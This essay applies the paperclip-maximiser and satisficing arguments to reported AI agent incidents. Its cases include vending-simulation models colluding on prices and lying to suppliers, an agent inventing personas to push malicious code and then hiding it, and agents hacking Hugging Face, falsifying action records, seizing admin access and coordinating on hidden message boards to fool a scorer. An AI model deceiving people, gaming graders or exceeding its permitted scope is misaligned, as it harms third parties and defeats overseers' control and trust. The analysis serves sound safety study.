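### Settling for enough

Satisficing means accepting any plan that scores above a set threshold, without looking for the best one. It is different from having a modest goal. Bostrom's agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips never stops checking its count, whereas a satisficer stops once it is sure enough that the count is right.

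An agent that settles for a set number of paperclips can still do harm. Suppose the number is 90. Buying ore yields 100, cutting off the town's heating yields 350 and poisoning the water yields 400, so the agent finds all three acceptable. If it picks one at random, it has a two in three chance of attacking the town. If it takes the first plan it thinks of, the residents' lives depend on which plan that is. If the price of ore goes up and buying it yields only 80 paperclips, the agent will accept only the two plans that kill people. It might also build a maximiser to make the paperclips, since that would probably produce more than 90 too.

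But satisficing makes a side constraint easier to keep. A maximiser that may not harm the town gives up 300 paperclips by obeying, so it would gain from a loophole, a lenient interpretation of the rule or a successor not bound by it. A satisficer under the same constraint buys the ore, makes its 100 paperclips and has no reason to look for a way round the rule. This holds only if the rule permits a plan that scores high enough. If ore becomes too expensive, the agent must accept falling short of 90, or it will have the same reason as a maximiser to get round the rule.

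## How AI systems have acted when a rule blocked a goal

Companies now run AI agents built on language models, and testers have watched some of these agents encounter rules that blocked their tasks. As far as anyone can tell, none of them is a strict maximiser, but they can resemble one to varying degrees. An agent resembles the paperclip maximiser if it cares about a rule only because of the consequences of breaking it, and if it gathers money, access or computing power whenever these would help.

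### Why language models might do better

There is a good argument that language models shouldn't behave like this. A person who takes a job making paperclips knows without being told that she may not kill people to take their wire. According to Thorstad, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that language models know this kind of thing too, and that their consistently high degree of moral understanding makes them much less prone to exploit a badly worded goal.

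Thorstad extends the argument to goals that a system picks up by accident, such as the goal of the agent that collected keys and ignored the chests. He thinks a system trained on text about nearly every subject is unlikely to make that mistake, and he found that GPT-4o could readily explain why hoarding keys would be pointless.

The argument is that training teaches a model to understand limits, and that a model that understands limits will respect them. The first step seems right, but the second is less secure, since a swindler has to understand honesty to imitate it. The useful evidence therefore comes from cases where a model could do better at its task by going past a limit it understood.

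For its *Agentic Misalignment* experiments (2025), Anthropic constructed scenarios in which a model's goal was blocked. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints passages reporting that models from every major provider tested showed at least some willingness to do harm when they had enough autonomy and something obstructed their goals. The harm included blackmail, corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, actions that could lead to someone's death. Anthropic attributes this to deliberate strategic reasoning and not to confusion, which counts against inferring how a model will act from what it understands. But Anthropic wrote the scenarios to see whether models would do harm, and "at least some willingness" is not an estimate of how often they would do so elsewhere. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case in real use.

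### Running a shop for the bank balance

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, gives them a goal quite like making paperclips. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the company's simulation, in which a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. The model orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. It starts with $500. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, notes that only the final bank balance counts towards the model's score. In a competitive version called Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

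The rules in question apply to any real shop. In most countries, it is illegal for a business to fix prices with its rivals or lie to customers about refunds.

Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, finished its year with an average of about $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Inc. quotes Andon Labs as saying that Opus 4.6 took concerning actions more often than earlier models. It colluded on prices, lied to suppliers and exploited a competitor's desperate situation. It also offered one customer a $3.50 refund but, after further reasoning, did not pay it.

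Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8, a later model, had given up every deceptive and power-seeking practice on the company's list except price-fixing, which was less frequent but evidently deliberate. The model also earned less. Its restraint may have contributed, but at its highest effort setting it also had to condense its memory more than twice as often.

The earlier behaviour then returned in Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how the model invented a rival quote to press a supplier for a lower price, and how it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of another business simulation. It also planned to make a competitor depend on it for wholesale stock, so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

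In an Arena round in July 2026, the newer Claude Opus 5 competed with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

Opus 5 broke the most agreements in the round but came second. TechFeed reports final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* links Opus 5's record balance of $11,182 to its broken deals, but TechFeed reports that figure as its average when it ran a business alone.

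The models' pursuit of money is weak evidence of paperclip-maximiser reasoning, because money was their goal and not a means to something else. Fable 5's plan to control a rival's supply is stronger evidence, because nobody asked it to gain power over competitors and it saw that power as a way to raise its balance. Opus 5 likewise moved into wholesaling, although its assigned business was retail.

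Still, a model that recognises a simulation may play to win, as people do in Monopoly. The differences between versions are also hard to explain if these models are maximisers. Opus 4.8 had the same goal as Opus 4.6 in the same kind of business, but it gave up most of the misconduct. The designers seem to have changed the limits on what the model would do for money, and a pure maximiser has no such limits to change.

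Anthropic announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models days before reports of the Arena round appeared. Both results could be correct, because a model might rarely deceive people across a wide range of situations but still do it often when only profit counts. An average over many situations is therefore poor evidence of how a model behaves in that particular one.

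### A limit that nobody spelled out

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests, among other things, how well AI agents can hack. The agents may break into systems, but only within each task's scope and rules. AISI says its staff read the records of its published evaluations to check that no model improved its score by cheating.

In July 2026, AISI asked agents to find a piece of protected data in a simulated computer network. OpenAI, whose models were among those tested, says the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of bounds. AISI had also given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, but didn't tell them what else they could or couldn't do there.

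According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the permitted scope in 10 of 122 runs, taking 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The five other models took none in the remaining 44 runs. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

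In that effort, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press a real maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged its contribution, the agent edited what it had posted earlier to make the contribution look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI had relied on something like Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument when it didn't tell the agents to avoid deceiving people online. At least one agent apparently needed that instruction, but AISI explains that it had not been clear that models with alignment training would need it.

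This isn't yet a refutation, because the agent may not have known that the people were real. AISI calls the evidence on this mixed. The edited posts suggest that the agent knew the maintainer would object, but it might have expected a fictional maintainer to object too if it thought the situation was a game. So we can't tell from the incident alone whether the agent missed the unspoken limit or noticed it and ignored it.

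A faulty prompt also led the agent, in some runs, to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond its task. That would make its conduct more understandable, and perhaps easier to prevent. But AISI reports that in other runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the problem as intended and still went beyond its task, so impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation.

The agent acquired online accounts and left instructions for other agents to reuse them. But no agent tried to escape the test environment or attack AISI's own systems. The agents took what was useful for the task, and there is no sign that they sought more.

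This incident seems unlikely to have been a stunt to advertise powerful new models, because AISI doesn't sell models and much of its account concerns its own mistakes, including a lack of monitoring designed to catch such behaviour as it happened. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that some commentators wondered whether such incidents were stunts of this kind.

### A limit with a sanction attached

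In the same month, a much larger group of agents broke a rule that their instructions did state. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of test tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a target program and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The instructions told the agent to use only one named flaw and warned that it would fail if it used any other approach.

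*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, covers what followed. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and records.

ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its targets can't be broken into using the named flaw. This unintentionally made the sanction useless for agents given those targets, because they would fail whether they obeyed the rule or were caught cheating. Like a company with no assets, or an AI system that expects its owner to delete it anyway, they had nothing to lose by cheating.

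OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board in about five days. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without using the named flaw.

The agents could have submitted these flags and passed, because OpenAI wasn't checking how agents obtained them. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check the record of their actions and fail any agent that had cheated.

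This sanction didn't deter the agents, despite a high chance of detection, because obeying was worth nothing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that passing is worth 1, failing is worth 0, and an agent is 95% sure the scorer checks its record. Handing in the flag is then worth 0.05. If the agent thinks it has a one in five chance of finding a way to fool the check, looking for one first raises the value to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.24. An honest attempt at an impossible task is worth 0. The imagined check therefore gave the agents a reason to look for a better way to cheat.

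The agents looked for a way around the rule on a large scale. Some tried to swap their targets for easier ones, some tried to falsify the records of their actions, and others tried to interfere with the grading. These efforts led to the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where the agents hoped to find out how the scorer worked. About 700 agents took part. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in.

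OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the attackers were at most a few per cent of the total. But METR studied only the agents that found the board, and very few of those declined to take part. We don't know how many of the others would have declined if they had found it.

The models involved also weren't typical. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent and never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, but OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop it from hacking. METR thinks those filters would probably have blocked many of the actions in the attack.

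### Understanding without restraint

This incident is a better test of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument than AISI's, because the agents wrote out their reasoning. METR searched samples of 10 to 30 records and found that agents often acknowledged that they or others were doing something unintended. It found no agent that had concluded attacking Hugging Face was part of its task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was out of scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

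Here the models had the understanding described in the argument, but most of them acted against it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could fairly reply that they claim only that language models are less likely to exploit a bad instruction. But understanding makes a model safer only if it affects what the model does.

A few agents did hold back. One decided that the attack was malicious and stayed out of it. Another found that it could shut down Hugging Face's machines and chose not to on ethical grounds, though it kept using stolen credentials. A third considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset and asked the board for consent. Another agent, which was taking part in the attack, refused because the email would mean manipulating a real person, and nobody sent it.

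This agent was willing to break into a company's computers but not to send a stranger a polite email. The rule about strangers worked like a side constraint, while a hard task could outweigh the rule about break-ins. A paperclip maximiser wouldn't draw this odd distinction, and would have sent the email if that helped.

None of the agents alerted a human. METR found that only three to six considered it. They decided that reporting wasn't their job or that they had no way to do it, but none looked for a way. Some raised concerns on the message board and treated it as having the authority to settle them.

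### What the agents were after

METR used an AI system to identify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Each agent could have more than one motive.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
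| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting a target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of them, the main motive was to understand the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or records. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail, so the exact figures are unreliable, but it is clear enough that, overall, the agents were trying to pass their tests.

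The agents also sought resources. Two-thirds of this group were interested in infrastructure or credentials in general. Agents took over a server someone else had rented because it gave them freer internet access. By 13 July they had gained administrator control of the internal OpenAI service that supplied their software, though METR doesn't know what, if anything, they did with it.

The premise about resources predicts this behaviour, but it seems to have remained a means to an end. One agent, which handed out hundreds of assignments to others, looked for a connection between Hugging Face's computers and the target programs. When the agents it sent found none, it appeared to give up the attack. An agent seeking control for its own sake would have had reason to continue, although this agent's record ends soon afterwards, so it may simply have run out of its budget.

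METR found that other agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help and just hoped to find something interesting. They were less calculating than a maximiser would be, but not obviously safer. An agent that collects access in case it proves useful may have no point at which it can stop, unlike one that takes only what its plan requires.

The incident only modestly supports instrumental convergence, because the agents' goals were so alike. Their tasks were different but of the same kind, and they believed the same scorer would judge them, so it isn't surprising that they sought the same things. A stronger test would give some agents a hacking task and others a poem to write, and check whether both groups looked for credentials.

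### Weighing the odds, and sacrificing themselves

Some of the agents' reasoning closely resembles the expected-value calculations in the paperclip argument. One agent had set up a device that might reveal how the scorer worked but might also spoil its own submission. It was over 90% confident in the flag it already had. It estimated that the device would help only in the remaining 5% of cases or fewer, and that the chance of spoiling the submission was perhaps more than 20%. It deleted the device minutes before submitting.

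Other agents instead ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the rest. Coordinators looked for agents that had little of their budget left, or that believed they had already spoiled their records, and pressed them to volunteer. One agent that still had a very large budget worried about wasting it, but went ahead after reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

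The agent's conclusion doesn't follow from its own task, even though that sentence sounds like a maximiser's. If it had nothing left to gain for itself, its task gave it no reason to agree or refuse, so it must have given some weight to the others' success. Another volunteer appealed to fairness, and many agents shared discoveries that didn't benefit them.

So these agents weren't each maximising their own score. They may have adopted the group's success as a goal or been doing as they were told, since one researcher said they had been trained to work with other agents in certain cases. Either way, caring about something besides their own task didn't make them safer for people outside the group. They seem to have had some of the concern for others and for fairness that keeps Thorstad from robbing a bank, but they applied it mainly to one another.

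### A lasting drive, or a bad week?

Unlike a patient maximiser, these agents mostly didn't hide their intentions from people who could stop them. At least 20% of them showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and about 7% managed to falsify part of those records, but only in small tests. In the cases METR examined, the agents aimed to fool the automated scorer, not the people running the test, and they planned this openly in written reasoning that a scorer with full access could also have read.

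The records were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It tended to take the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and METR can't rule out that it misled them. The finding that agents rarely tried to hide from people is therefore less certain than the finding that they attacked Hugging Face.

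Ordinary security measures also worked once people noticed. On 13 July, Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents. Some of them recorded that their credentials had stopped working and decided to wait. Most of the agents had already stopped by then, probably because something outside their control had ended their runs, so we don't know how the whole group would have responded to losing access.

One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one. How often the behaviour recurred is a stronger reason to take it that seriously than the events of that week. OpenAI says agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. On 26 June, an agent gained administrator control of the same internal service. OpenAI replaced that service on 6 July, which wiped the messages, but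 by 8 July new agents had started another board. The agent that later set up the main board didn't know about this one.

Separate copies found the same means again over those weeks because they had similar training and were in similar situations. No single agent was pursuing a plan throughout, so this isn't a lasting drive in the sense of one agent that keeps wanting more. That difference may matter little to anyone trying to prevent the behaviour, since wiping one board did not stop the next copy from starting another. Mythos 5, which a different company trained, also left messages offering to work with other agents in AISI's test. METR's investigation did not cover whether such agents would do more serious harm in other circumstances, or how training produces the behaviour.
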